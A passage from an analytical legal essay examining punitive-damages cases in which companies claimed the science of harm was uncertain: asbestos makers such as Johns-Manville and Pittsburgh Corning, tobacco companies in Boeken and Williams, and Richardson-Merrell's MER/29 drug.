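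Brown may have sincerely believed that American workers fared better than English ones, but "milder" does not mean harmless, and someone who thinks the evidence is on his side normally wants it published. The two men were trying to keep a trade magazine from discussing asbestosis at all. Clifford wrote that the company had taken "affirmative steps to conceal" the danger from the public, and this weighed heavily in his decision.

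Johns-Manville's appeal relied more on policy than on science. By then the company was a defendant in more than 11,000 cases, and it argued that the compensation it faced was punishment enough. Clifford replied that, without punitive damages, a company that knew of a danger would have an advantage over one that did not, because it could build the expected compensation into its prices. He also held that plaintiffs could use evidence of what the company knew to support a punitive claim, even though New Jersey had made the same evidence irrelevant to compensation in asbestos cases.

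New Jersey still used the ordinary standard of proof, and Clifford did not decide whether the state should adopt the clear-and-convincing standard. The stricter standard would probably not have changed the result, since the lower appeals court had called the proof against Johns-Manville overwhelming.

### What a danger to factory workers proved about installers

Joseph Martin installed insulation from 1939 to 1978 and never worked for an asbestos manufacturer. He argued that the companies he sued should pay punitive damages because doctors had known about asbestosis since the 1930s, yet none of them put a warning on its products before 1964. In *Martin v. Johns-Manville* (1985), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that his evidence was too weak to go to a jury, even on the ordinary standard of proof.

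The lead opinion, which only two of the six justices endorsed, relied on the difference between making asbestos products and installing them. It concluded that before the 1960s, doctors knew considerably more about the danger to factory workers than about the danger to installers. Martin's own expert, Dr. Thomas Mancuso, agreed that installers generally had minimal exposure compared with factory workers. The jury also heard a passage from a 1978 book that Selikoff had written with a colleague. They wrote that by the early 1960s scientists had already reported the essential evidence, but "not yet in a fashion to be universally convincing". This concession helped the manufacturers, especially because Selikoff's own research had done so much to establish the danger.

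Mancuso was a consultant to one manufacturer, Philip Carey, in 1962 and 1963. In September 1963 he recommended that the company tell its employees they might develop asbestos disease, and it did nothing. His advice also featured in a case brought by the company's own factory workers, *Neal v. Carey Canadian Mines, Ltd*, in which Judge Bechtle (1982) let a punitive award stand. The lead opinion in *Martin* distinguished *Neal* because Martin was an installer, not a factory employee.

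As applied to Philip Carey, that distinction is less convincing than the opinion suggests. Mancuso testified that in the same month he had told the company's executives that asbestos was a health risk wherever it was present, and that pipefitters and boilermakers were in danger too. He had also stressed to company staff that insulation workers faced risks despite their low exposure. An executive who listened to him knew that the danger extended beyond the factory. But Martin had argued only that the manufacturers had access to the medical literature, not that they understood the danger to installers. His complaint about missing warnings also concerned the years before 1964, and Mancuso's report came only about three months before that period ended. The case against the other manufacturers was weaker still, because they had never employed Mancuso.

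### Pittsburgh Corning's file

*Godwin* is the more difficult case, because the company's records cover the years when the science was changing. In 1962 Pittsburgh Corning bought a plant in Tyler, Texas, and began making Unibestos, a pipe and block insulation that was about 60 percent asbestos, compared with 10 to 15 percent in most competing products. A Baltimore jury found that the company deserved punishment for exposures from 1965 onward, and the company owed three plaintiffs about $2.85 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs were steelworkers and pipefitters, or their survivors, who sued over exposure at a steel mill where others had handled the insulation.

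The company had known from the beginning that asbestos could be dangerous. Its staff collected medical articles in 1962, most of them about mining and textiles. Richard Gaze, the chief chemist of its South African asbestos supplier, discussed the hazards with its managers before they entered the business. He recommended hiring a medical director, and they then hired Dr. L. B. Grant as a medical consultant. When an insulator in Norfolk, Virginia, asked about the dust from sawing Unibestos, the company replied in January 1963 that it contained no hazardous chemicals. It also said that the fibers could cause "discomfort" and that its own workers wore respirators.

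In October 1965 Pittsburgh Corning sent an engineer, Ronald Francis, to its supplier's factory in England. There he saw a newspaper article about mesothelioma among asbestos workers, their spouses and people who lived near the factories. He also saw that the English machines had shrouds to contain the dust, and Gaze told him that Pittsburgh Corning's dust levels were too high. Francis reported this to the company's president, who refused to spend an estimated $180,000 on shrouding because the company's second plant, in Port Allegany, Pennsylvania, was not making a profit. Francis testified that people at the company thought he was an alarmist, since state inspectors had found that the plant met the threshold limit. The inspectors found the same in January 1966.

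Grant followed the scientific argument in his memos over the next three years. In April 1966 he reported that a scientist at the U.S. Public Health Service had told an industry meeting that Selikoff's claims lacked a scientific basis. He added that the claims' most serious effect had been on relations with customers and the public. That August he assured a shipyard in Maine that X-rays of Unibestos factory workers had revealed no dust disease, and that amosite, the type of asbestos in Unibestos, had "thus far not been incriminated" as a cause of asbestosis. A year later he attended the meeting where Cooper questioned the threshold limit.

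In June 1968 one of Pittsburgh Corning's lawyers passed on Grant's opinion that installers breathed much higher concentrations of dust than factory workers. That November the company began printing a notice on its cartons that told users to avoid breathing the dust, and to wear a respirator if they could not ventilate the area. A memo that Grant apparently wrote in January 1969 told managers that the threshold limit did not protect workers, that no one had ever studied the installation of Unibestos, and that the best protection would be to replace asbestos with something else. In 1970 the Navy said it would stop buying Unibestos. Pittsburgh Corning argued that its long fibers should settle faster than those of other brands, and paid University of California researchers to test this. They found that Unibestos released significantly more fiber than the three products they compared it with.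 The company stopped making Unibestos in February 1972.

The Supreme Court of Maryland wrote that this evidence "cuts both ways". Pittsburgh Corning had known about health risks, mostly to its own employees, but it had also tried to protect them, and it had warned its customers from 1968. A jury might think these efforts inadequate and self-interested, or even think the company grossly negligent, but that was not enough under the *Zenobia* rule. The plaintiffs had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that the company lacked a good-faith belief in the precautions it recommended, such as ventilation, wetting the material and respirators. The court saw even the theory about long fibers as a sign of good faith, because the Navy had agreed to wait for the test.

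### How well does the court's reading hold up?

Parts of the court's reasoning are persuasive. The $180,000 refusal looks terrible, but it concerned dust inside the company's own factory, when state inspectors said the factory met the accepted limit. The refusal would be strong evidence in a case brought by someone who had worked there, but it is weaker evidence that the company decided in bad faith to sell Unibestos to other people. The court also had a fair answer to the plaintiffs' claim that Grant's remark about public relations revealed bad faith. Grant reported in the same memo that a government public health scientist had told the industry not to trust Selikoff's results, which gave the company a real reason for doubt.

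The letter to the Maine shipyard deserved more suspicion. The plaintiffs pointed out that eight months before writing it, Grant had learned of a former Tyler worker who had won compensation in 1961. The court answered that the man had worked for the plant's previous owner, so Pittsburgh Corning would never have X-rayed him. Grant's statement could therefore be literally true. But Port Allegany had been open for only two and a half years, and in 1964 Grant and a vice president had recognized that some Tyler employees were more likely to become disabled because they had been exposed for longer. Jurors could infer that Grant knew a clean X-ray meant little for a recently hired worker. The shipyard presumably wanted to know whether the insulation was safe over a working life, and his letter could easily have misled it.

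The court's account of good faith has a larger problem. A belief that asbestos is safe *if* workers wear respirators and wet the material is a reason to tell them to do so, and it does not justify silence. At the August 1967 meeting, Cooper reported that only about 20 percent of the insulators he had observed used respirators. Pittsburgh Corning put no warning on its cartons for another 15 months. The court stressed that the warning came within months of the lawyer's letter of June 1968, but in that letter the lawyer also asked how a label might affect a lawsuit the company was already defending.

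In another case about the same product, a federal appeals court found the company's delay in warning users deliberate, though the Maryland court had treated the company as acting promptly. Judge Newman (1990) wrote in *Simpson v. Pittsburgh Corning Corporation* that the evidence showed the company had delayed partly because it feared weakening its defense in a lawsuit and its position in negotiations with its employees. The court upheld $2.3 million in punitive damages. The decision does not prove that Maryland's judges misread the papers. New York let juries punish "utter disregard" of safety on the ordinary standard of proof, and the company's appeal was mainly about due process, so Newman did not have to decide whether the evidence was sufficient.

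The wording of Pittsburgh Corning's 1968 warning also counts against the company. In 1964 Johns-Manville had been preparing a label stating that breathing asbestos "in excessive quantities over long periods of time may be harmful". Pittsburgh Corning repeated the rest of that label almost word for word but left out this sentence. Users learned that the product contained asbestos and that they should not breathe the dust, but not that the dust could make them ill.

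The evidence conflicted on whether the 1968 notice had appeared on the cartons. Several witnesses, including people who had made or sold Unibestos, never saw it, and Grant had sworn in January 1969 that the company used no warnings. To show that the notice had appeared, the company offered photographs, internal memos and testimony from the managers involved. The court sided with the company because the plaintiffs had not made their version "highly probable". Its view of the evidence is reasonable, but jurors normally decide which witnesses to believe, and these jurors had voted to punish the company for its conduct both before and after 1968.

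The court read the evidence against the other two defendants just as generously. In 1967 an insurance manager wrote to executives at ACandS, an installation contractor, about its workers' asbestosis claims. "None of us have seemingly been willing to meet it head on," he wrote. The plaintiffs called this a smoking gun. But the manager went on to recommend X-rays and dust control, and the court read the letter as evidence that he thought asbestos could be handled safely. An official of the third company, Porter Hayden, had told a superintendent to keep quiet about a worker's asbestosis settlement so that others would not file claims. This concealed the settlement from other installers, but the three plaintiffs were bystanders, and the court found too little evidence that Porter Hayden knew bystanders like them were in danger.

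The court was most convincing about the years before August 1967, when a company could cite a recognized limit, repeated inspections and a government scientist's doubts. The plaintiffs had the better argument about the next 15 months, because by then Grant had heard that workers were getting sick at exposures below the limit and that most installers were not protecting themselves. But the evidence for that period may prove only that the company was slow and worried about its lawsuits, which is not enough for punitive damages in Maryland.

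### After scientists accepted the danger

Few later rulings show how long the defense lasted. *Punitive Damages in Asbestos Personal Injury Litigation*, an article in favor of deferring punitive claims, offers a likely reason: from 1991, the judge overseeing the federal asbestos docket set those claims aside and let the compensation claims proceed.

*Pfeifer v. John Crane* (2013), a California Court of Appeal case, did reach judgment. William Pfeifer replaced asbestos gaskets and packing, which seal pipes and valves, in the Navy from 1963 to 1971 and then as a civilian boiler technician until 1982. He was diagnosed with mesothelioma in 2009. A jury ordered the manufacturer, John Crane, to pay $14.5 million in punitive damages, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award under the clear-and-convincing evidence standard.

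A medical expert testified that by 1960 scientists generally accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. John Crane said it had learned of asbestos's dangers only in 1970. From 1975 it monitored the air in its factories and controlled the dust, as federal rules required. In 1981 it prepared a safety sheet for its employees, which stated that too much asbestos caused asbestosis and cancer. The company gave customers the sheet only if they asked and put no warning on its products until 1983.

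John Crane's defense was also about dose. The company said it had believed in good faith that graphite and other binding materials trapped the fibers in its gaskets, so users did not breathe them. Federal rules did exempt a product from labeling if no foreseeable use would release more than a set amount of fiber. But John Crane had never measured what its products released, even though it knew that workers tore out old gaskets with power brushes and compressed air. The court reasoned that the rules effectively required the company to find out whether the exemption applied. John Crane could have done so, since it was already measuring fiber in its own factories.

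GRSM's *California path to punitive damages*, a defense-side law firm's commentary, objects that the court punished a company for failing to test a product that everyone thought was safe. The Navy's studies had apparently classed the gaskets and packing as "nondusty". This is a good point about Pfeifer's naval service, but the court based the award mainly on what the company did afterward. He spent eleven more years replacing gaskets, and for most of that time the manufacturer was controlling the same hazard in its own factories.

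The two courts also used the Secretary of Labor's 1972 statement in opposite ways. The Maryland judges emphasized the unresolved dispute over a safe level, which supported a company's belief that careful users would not be harmed. The California judges quoted the sentence about what no one disputed, because it undercut John Crane's claim that it had thought its products safe. Both uses are defensible, because Pittsburgh Corning stopped making its product in 1972, whereas John Crane kept selling without warnings for another decade.

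### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Plaintiff's work | Standard of proof | Punitive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fischer* | Handled raw fiber, 1938–1945 | Ordinary | Upheld |
| *Martin* | Installed insulation, 1939–1978 | Ordinary | Never reached the jury |
| *Godwin* | Worked near insulation at a steel mill | Clear and convincing | Reversed |
| *Pfeifer* | Replaced gaskets, 1963–1982 | Clear and convincing | Upheld |

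Claims both failed and succeeded under each standard of proof, so the standard does not explain this pattern. A better predictor is how closely the danger the company knew about matched the plaintiff's work. Johns-Manville knew that people who handled raw fiber, as Fischer did, became ill. In *Martin* and *Godwin*, the plaintiffs had to extend the known danger from factory workers to installers, or from installers to bystanders, and the science supporting that extension was new or missing when the companies acted.

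Arguments about dose worked when the company had some measurements to support them. Pittsburgh Corning's readings from its factories were within a limit that health officials had recommended. They were poor evidence that users were safe, because they weren't taken where people sawed Unibestos. John Crane had no measurements of what its gaskets released.

A company's failure to warn became harder to excuse as the evidence built up. A company that gave no warning in 1964 could cite Fleischer's survey and the threshold limit. By the late 1970s, a company that had read the federal rules knew that asbestos dust caused cancer and could dispute only whether its own product released enough dust to cause it.

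Concealment made *Fischer* an easy case, but a plaintiff could win without it. There was no evidence that John Crane had asked an editor to suppress an article. The court inferred the company's state of mind from the fact that it took care to protect its own employees but failed to warn its customers. Pittsburgh Corning had acted in much the same way before November 1968, but the judges in that case themselves inferred an innocent state of mind.

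That suggests the courts reviewed the verdicts differently. The California Court of Appeal held that if substantial evidence supported the jury's conclusion, it did not matter that jurors could reasonably have drawn a different one. In *Godwin*, the Maryland court repeatedly held that evidence open to more than one interpretation could not be clear and convincing. Under Maryland's approach, a company with ambiguous records has a good chance of avoiding punitive damages even after a jury has read those records and decided against it.

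## Why did the tobacco companies' claim of an open scientific controversy fail?

Cigarette makers publicly insisted for more than forty years that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused disease, whereas asbestos makers had mostly tried to keep the medical question out of print. Smokers' lawyers eventually obtained the cigarette companies' internal papers, showing that people inside the industry had accepted much of what it was denying. By the time juries returned the large punitive awards, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was hardly relying on scientific uncertainty and argued instead that everyone had known for decades that cigarettes were dangerous.

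### How the companies kept the question open

The claim of controversy was partly true at first. In 1950, a British study by Richard Doll and Bradford Hill and an American study both linked smoking to lung cancer, but the press and the British health department were not convinced. Doll and Hill then began a study of 40,000 British doctors that they expected to take five years. They published in 1954, after two years and 35 deaths from lung cancer, because they thought the result was already clear enough. The American Cancer Society tried to disprove their findings with a study of 190,000 people but ended up agreeing with them. Justice Hastings (2005) reviewed this history in *Boeken v. Philip Morris Inc*, a California appeal, and wrote that scientists were evenly divided until about 1956 but that the link was indisputable by 1960.

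In January 1954 several tobacco companies, including Philip Morris, published "A Frank Statement" in newspapers nationwide. They told readers that distinguished authorities saw no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that numerous scientists questioned the statistics. They also promised to research the question and to tell the public immediately if they found tobacco harmful. Doll, who testified for the smoker in *Boeken*, called the statement a "bald untruth" because most scientists already knew better. That seems too harsh on the claim about scientists' doubts, since the court thought opinion was evenly split at the time and the two large 1954 studies had not yet appeared. The promise is harder to defend, because Philip Morris's own expert testified that the industry did not publicly admit that smoking was harmful until about 2000.

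The companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, in the Frank Statement. Hastings described the committee as a public relations organization, despite its name. Its staff issued press releases, cultivated journalists, supplied material for editorials and helped writers with books such as *Smoke Without Fear*. In the late 1950s the companies also formed a trade association, the Tobacco Institute, to speak for them.

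The companies used uncertainty about how smoking caused cancer to cast doubt on whether it did. In 1957 the committee's scientific director said that no substance in tobacco smoke was known to cause cancer in humans. This was literally true, because nobody had yet identified the responsible chemical, but researchers had already shown that smoking caused the disease. The Tobacco Institute also promoted rival explanations after scientists had rejected them. In 1965 it publicized the statistician Ronald Fisher's theory that a genetic factor made people both want to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer, although studies in three countries had contradicted the theory in the 1950s.

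The companies also kept calling for more research. Bowman Gray, the president of R.J. Reynolds, told Congress in the 1960s that uncertainty was very high and that definitive answers would need much more work. Meanwhile, the major companies had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to test for cancer in animals. According to Courthouse News' *Oregon High Court Backs $79.5M Smoker Award*, Oregon's judges concluded that the industry had fostered a "sham impression" of vigorous research while its research institution avoided the question.

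The best-known description of the strategy comes from a 1969 memo at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker. "Doubt is our product," its marketing staff wrote, reasoning that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. Critics now use the term "manufactured doubt" for public uncertainty that a company creates or prolongs to protect its sales. The memo is strong evidence of what Brown & Williamson wanted smokers to think, but it is weaker evidence of what the company's scientists thought, and it does not show what anyone at Philip Morris knew.

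### What they said in public and in private

The fullest findings on that question come from *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a federal case without a jury in which the Justice Department sued the major companies under the racketeering laws. Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking and health. She ordered them to publish corrective statements but did not award punitive damages, which the government could not seek in that kind of case. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. Kessler weighed the evidence herself, whereas Hastings had to read the *Boeken* evidence as favorably as possible to the jury's verdict. However, she applied the ordinary standard of proof rather than the clear-and-convincing standard.

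The table compares some of the industry's public positions with its internal ones. The 1962 and 1963 documents were part of the evidence before Kessler, and the other entries come from *Boeken*.

| Question | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | 1962: the Tobacco Institute told CBS that the causes of lung cancer were still unknown | 1962: a Reynolds chemist wrote that the evidence against cigarette smoke was overwhelming and the evidence on the other side scant |
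| Is nicotine addictive? | 1994: company executives denied it to Congress under oath | 1963: Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company sold an addictive drug. Early 1980s: a Philip Morris officer called smoking "addicting as hell" |
| Would the companies share what they found? | 1954: they promised to tell the public at once if tobacco proved harmful | 1977: a Philip Morris supervisor suggested that the company "bury" a study if nicotine withdrawal resembled the effects of morphine |

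The first row is the most damaging because its two statements have matching dates, though they came from different organizations. Reynolds's president repeated the public position to Congress about three years after the company's own chemist rejected it.

The companies had a somewhat better excuse on addiction than the table suggests. The Surgeon General's 1964 report called smoking a "habituation" and not an addiction, because many experts then thought that an addictive drug had to intoxicate people and lead to antisocial behavior. A company could honestly have used the word the same way then. But the World Health Organization dropped the distinction the next year, and Philip Morris's researchers had recognized by 1959 that addiction was a probable reason people smoked. In the early 1980s, Philip Morris refused to let one of its scientists, Paul Mele, publish a paper on nicotine tolerance.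 His superiors told him the company did not want the public to know that nicotine produced dependence.

### Why a dispute the company helped create is poor evidence of doubt

Disagreement among outside experts normally helps a defendant because its managers were probably reading the same conflicting papers. Suppose jurors start out thinking it equally likely that a company knew of a danger and that it was honestly unsure. If nobody was steering the debate, they might expect scientists to be publicly divided 90 percent of the time when a company was honestly unsure, and only 20 percent of the time when it knew. Learning that scientists were divided should then raise their estimate that the company was unsure from 50 percent to about 82 percent.

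Now suppose the company would have kept the debate going whatever it believed, so that jurors would expect to see public disagreement 90 percent of the time either way. They then learn nothing from the disagreement about what the company believed, so their estimate stays at 50 percent.

This only takes away the company's evidence. An estimate of 50 percent is still too low to justify punishing anyone, so the plaintiff needs separate proof of what managers believed. A public campaign is not enough, because companies also campaign for things they sincerely believe. Testimony about the campaign's purpose hurt Philip Morris. William Farone, a chemist who joined its laboratory in 1976, said that Thomas Osdene, a senior scientist there, had described his mission as to "maintain the controversy". This suggests that Osdene doubted the controversy was real, since he would have had much less need to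 maintain it if he thought it was.

Nor does a company's campaign make every doubter a fraud. Fisher was an eminent statistician, and some leading scientists questioned the link for reasons of their own. Jurors should set aside the doubt that depended on the industry's efforts and ask how much remains. In 1955 a good deal would have remained, and a company sued over a cigarette sold that year had a respectable argument. By 1965 there was almost none. (The inference is also weaker where the science is still open, as it was in *Echeverria*, the talc case, even though the manufacturer had worked to avoid an adverse conclusion.)

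Even honest doubt might not have protected the companies in states where the size of the risk matters. According to evidence in *Boeken*, smoking-related diseases kill 18 to 36 percent of smokers. A manager who accepted those figures, but saw only an even chance that smoking caused these diseases, would still have put a smoker's risk of dying from smoking at 9 to 18 percent, several times the risk from the hypothetical drug that killed 1 patient in 50. Nobody had such figures in 1954, so the calculation is fair only for later years, when an even chance was no longer a reasonable estimate.

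### *Boeken*: a $3 billion verdict

Richard Boeken started smoking whole cigarettes at 13 and was smoking two packs a day by 1957. He learned in 1999 that he had lung cancer. In 2001 a Los Angeles jury found that Philip Morris had defrauded him and sold him a defective product. The jury awarded about $5.5 million in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages, which California allows only on clear and convincing evidence.

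Much of the evidence of what the companies knew came from former employees. Farone testified that when he arrived at Philip Morris, its scientists commonly understood nicotine to be addictive. He also said that in 1984 the company closed research programs that could have shown that cigarettes were addictive or caused cancer. Mele had worked in a secret laboratory where the staff were never to use the words "drug" or "addiction" and called cancer "biological activity". Philip Morris also had a laboratory in Germany for its more sensitive health research. Osdene received its reports at home and destroyed them after reading them.

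On appeal, Philip Morris argued that it had no duty to disclose what it knew and that Boeken had not relied on anything it said. It did not argue that the science had been unsettled, or even contest the evidence that it had made false statements with intent to defraud. Its summary of the evidence left out most of what the jury had heard about its knowledge, an omission Hastings called naive at best and "an attempt to deceive" at worst. So *Boeken* is not a real test of the scientific defense, though it suggests that Philip Morris's lawyers had little faith in that defense by then.

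The controversy served mainly as evidence for the plaintiff. Boeken could not name a specific company statement from the 1960s, but he remembered hearing that the companies had refuted the health claims. He believed them and thought the government's warnings were political. He testified that he would have quit if Philip Morris had made the real risk clear. An expert on addiction explained that smokers who hear conflicting opinions choose the one that lets them keep smoking. Hastings accepted that jurors could infer that the company had understood and intended this effect.

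The courts kept the finding of fraud but reduced the award. The trial judge cut it from $3 billion to $100 million, and the appeals court cut it to $50 million. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court had said in *State Farm v. Campbell* that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Hastings chose a ratio of about nine to one. Philip Morris was earning nearly $15 million a day at the time of the trial, so $50 million was less than four days' profit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in March 2006, according to PBS's *Supreme Court Rejects Cigarette Award Case* (2006). Boeken had died in 2002. His widow's award was more than $81 million, including over $26 million in interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Widow's Legal Battle With Philip Morris Ends*.

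### *Williams*: punished for the deception

Jesse Williams, a Portland janitor, started smoking in the Army in 1950, later smoked three packs of Marlboros a day, and died of lung cancer in 1997. In 1999 an Oregon jury awarded his widow $821,485 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages, about 97 times as much.

The jurors had found for the plaintiff on two claims, fraud and the design of the cigarettes. Philip Morris's lawyers, Geller, Tager and colleagues, point out in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the jurors awarded punitive damages for the fraud but refused to award any for the design. Although the company presumably knew the same things about its cigarettes under both claims, these jurors were willing to punish it only for deceiving smokers.

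The Oregon Supreme Court upheld the full award in 2006. JURIST's *Philip Morris punitive damages ruling* (2006) quotes the court's description of the company's conduct as a scheme to defraud that had lasted nearly half a century. Throughout that time, Philip Morris had "reason to suspect" that it was damaging smokers' health, and for two decades or more it "absolutely knew". This distinction allows for some real uncertainty in the early years. But a company that has reason to suspect a danger and tells the public there is no proof of one is misleading people, and a fraud claim can succeed without proof that the company was certain.

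Philip Morris took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court three times. Its 2006 petition raised questions about the size of the award, how courts should review it, and whether the jury could punish the company for harming smokers who were not part of the lawsuit. The widow's lawyer had urged jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon. None of the petition's questions concerned whether the company had known that cigarettes were dangerous.

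The company won on that last question. *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* (Burrows, 2007), an analysis for Congress, describes the 5–4 decision that set aside the Oregon ruling in February 2007. The majority held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case, though it may consider the danger to others in judging how badly the defendant behaved. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether $79.5 million was too much.

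Oregon's high court then reinstated the award on a state procedural ground, because the jury instruction Philip Morris had proposed was flawed in other ways. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal in March 2009 (SCOTUSblog, *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Williams*). Philip Morris paid the family their 40 percent of the punitive damages that year. Oregon law reserves the other 60 percent for the state, but the company argued that Oregon had given up its share in a 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry. The state's high court rejected that argument in December 2011 and ordered the company to pay the rest (The Columbian, *Ore. court tells Philip Morris to pay up*, 2011).

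### "Everyone knew"

Philip Morris's main factual argument in these cases was that smokers understood the risk. This is a serious argument. A company that sells parachute jumps knows that some customers will die, but people don't generally consider it callous if the customers know that too. The Surgeon General reported the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1964, and warnings appeared on cigarette packages later that decade. Williams had learned as a child that smoking was unhealthy, taught his own children not to smoke, and called cigarettes "cancer sticks". His wife used to point to the warning labels and tell him that cigarettes would kill him.

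Some judges accepted a version of the argument. In 1999 a federal trial judge in Ohio ruled that smokers could not justifiably rely on the companies' statements when the dangers were common knowledge. The appeals court affirmed the result but rejected that part of the reasoning. Federal labeling law also limited the companies' liability. A 1969 act required a health warning on every package, and the judge in *Boeken* allowed jurors to hold Philip Morris liable for fraudulent concealment only if the concealment occurred before that year.

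The companies' own conduct weakens this argument, however, because they could hardly rely on the public to know about a danger while telling the public that it was unproven. When Williams's wife showed him the warnings, he answered that this was what the Surgeon General said, "not what [the] tobacco company says". On another occasion he told her that he had just heard a man on television say that tobacco did not cause cancer. Boeken dismissed the warnings for similar reasons.

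Timing and addiction weaken the argument further. Boeken and Williams had smoked for years before any warnings appeared, and by then stopping was difficult. Boeken tried hypnosis, courses, nicotine gum and patches, and was smoking again after surgery for lung cancer. Hastings rejected Philip Morris's claim that public knowledge made its conduct less reprehensible. He pointed to the false controversy, addiction, and the additives in the company's tobacco, including urea to speed up nicotine delivery.

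A company that pleads scientific uncertainty also has difficulty relying on public awareness of the danger. The public may believe in a danger that the company honestly doubts, but the company then thinks its customers are mistaken, so it can hardly have been counting on them to accept a risk that it did not believe in.

New York trial judge Karen Smith turned this point into a rule of evidence in *Rose v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (2005). Norma Rose had smoked from 1947 to 1993 and then developed lung cancer. Smith barred the companies from telling jurors, in the compensation phase of the trial, what the public knew unless the companies first showed that they had relied on that knowledge when designing their cigarettes. The claim was for negligent design, but her reasoning carries over to punitive damages because they also depend on what the company was thinking.

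### Punishments that failed

*Rose* is also the best example of a tobacco company escaping punishment. The jury divided liability for $3.42 million in compensation equally between Philip Morris and the successor to American Tobacco, and cleared Reynolds. It then ordered Philip Morris to pay $17.1 million in punitive damages but awarded none against American Tobacco. Smith had told jurors to apply the ordinary standard of proof. In her post-trial ruling, *Rose v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2005), she upheld the award, citing documents that tended to show Philip Morris's executives were fully aware of the dangers of addiction and lung cancer and had tried to conceal them.

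An appeals court threw out the whole case in April 2008, over two dissents. The only claim left at trial was that the companies should have sold only "light" cigarettes, with less tar and nicotine. Justice Friedman (2008), in the appeal of *Rose*, held that a safer design must still serve the product's purpose. He reasoned that a cigarette's only purpose is to satisfy smokers, and Rose had offered no evidence that light cigarettes would satisfy most of them. Without a valid claim for compensation, there could be no punitive damages. New York's highest court agreed by six votes to one that December, in *Adamo v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (2008). The majority thought that holding the companies liable would amount to banning regular cigarettes, and that legislators should make that decision. Neither court found that Philip Morris had been unsure of the danger.

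Other awards shrank. Horvitz & Levy's *Bullock v. Philip Morris* (2008) reported that, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Williams*, a California court reversed a $28 million punitive award to a smoker named Bullock. The new trial ended in an award of $13.8 million, which the court upheld in 2011. The dispute was again about the amount of punishment, not about what the company had known.

For decades, though, the companies paid no punitive damages to individual smokers. The first to collect any was Patricia Henley, a Californian whose case ended in 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Turns Away Philip Morris*. That was 51 years after the Frank Statement. The claim of controversy may well have helped the companies in court until their internal papers came out, but they also relied on the expense of litigation. Guardino and Daynard's *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct*,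 an article in favor of larger awards, quotes a lawyer for Reynolds who said in 1988 that the company won by making the other side spend all its money. The lack of earlier awards is therefore poor evidence that judges or juries believed the scientific question was open.

Philip Morris had a more reasonable complaint about light cigarettes. In New York, Rose said that it should have sold only light cigarettes because they were safer. In California, Hastings treated its sale of light cigarettes as a further reason to punish it, because they were no safer and customers thought they were. Scientists had honestly disagreed about whether they were safer. Smokers of light cigarettes tend to inhale more deeply or smoke more of them, and the experts in *Rose* disagreed about when researchers had begun to doubt the benefit. A defense expert said 1981, and one of Rose's experts said 2002. A company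 that had only the published studies could have been sincerely unsure for much of that period. But Philip Morris's own research had found that Marlboro Lights delivered as much tar as regular cigarettes, and after that the disagreement among outside scientists was a much weaker excuse.

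## How have drug and device makers fared when the evidence of harm was incomplete?

Unlike tobacco companies, drug makers can often show that their product has saved lives. Most useful drugs injure some of the people who take them, and doctors prescribe them anyway because they expect the benefits to be larger. Proving that a company knowingly sold a drug with a risk is therefore not enough to win punitive damages. The plaintiff usually also has to show that the company hid the risk, played it down or avoided looking into it.

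Much of the evidence about a drug arrives after the company starts selling it, because early trials may be too small to reveal a rare injury or too short to reveal one that takes years to develop. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a company's tests before approving a drug, so the company can say that government scientists had the same data and were not alarmed. This is a good argument if the company gave the agency all the data it had.

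### MER/29 and the falsified monkey chart

Richardson-Merrell began selling MER/29, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in June 1960 and withdrew it in April 1962 after reports that patients had developed cataracts. Hundreds of patients sued, and in 1967 two appeals courts disagreed about whether the company should pay punitive damages. In *Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc.*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, let Sidney Roginsky keep $17,500 in compensation but reversed his $100,000 punitive award. In *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc.*, the California Court of Appeal upheld $175,000 in compensation and $250,000 in punitive damages for Allen Toole, after the trial judge had halved the jury's $500,000 punitive award.

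More than 2,000 patients had taken MER/29 under observation before it went on sale, and over 100,000 people used it in 1960 with no reports of cataracts. But about 400,000 people eventually took the drug, and 490 of them reported cataracts from it, or roughly 1 in 800. At that rate, a group of 2,000 would have two or three cases on average and about a 9 percent chance of having none. Most users also took the drug for less than three months, so the lack of reports in 1960 showed little about the effects of long-term use.

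The worst evidence came from the company's laboratory. Beulah Jordan, a technician, said that Dr. Van Maanen, who ran the biological research division, had ordered her to falsify a chart of monkeys' weights. She recorded weights for animals after the laboratory had killed them and, according to the California judges, added a monkey that was never in the test. When she protested, her supervisor told her to do as Van Maanen said and "be quiet". The company then included the chart in its application to the FDA.

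| Evidence | Second Circuit | California Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The monkey chart | Van Maanen was a subordinate, and nobody proved that his superiors knew | Van Maanen was senior enough to make the company answerable |
| Eye damage in rats before launch | The company reported the first cases to the FDA. Nobody proved that managers knew of later ones | The company misreported one study, in which 9 of 10 rats had eye opacities, and withheld another, in which 25 of 36 had them |
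| A January 1961 report from Merck, another drug company, of cataracts in test animals | Repeating the experiment was reasonable, partly because Merck had used beagles, which are prone to cataracts | The company kept telling doctors that the drug was safe |

New York allowed punishment of a corporation only if its managers had ordered, joined in or approved the misconduct. In Judge Friendly's *Roginsky* opinion, the case therefore depended on what a few senior people believed. He wrote that the question was what the company feared MER/29 would do, not how it feared the FDA or doctors might react. The two main decision-makers, division president Frank Getman and research vice president Harold Werner, kept taking the drug themselves after Merck's report, so it is hard to believe that they expected it to damage their eyes.

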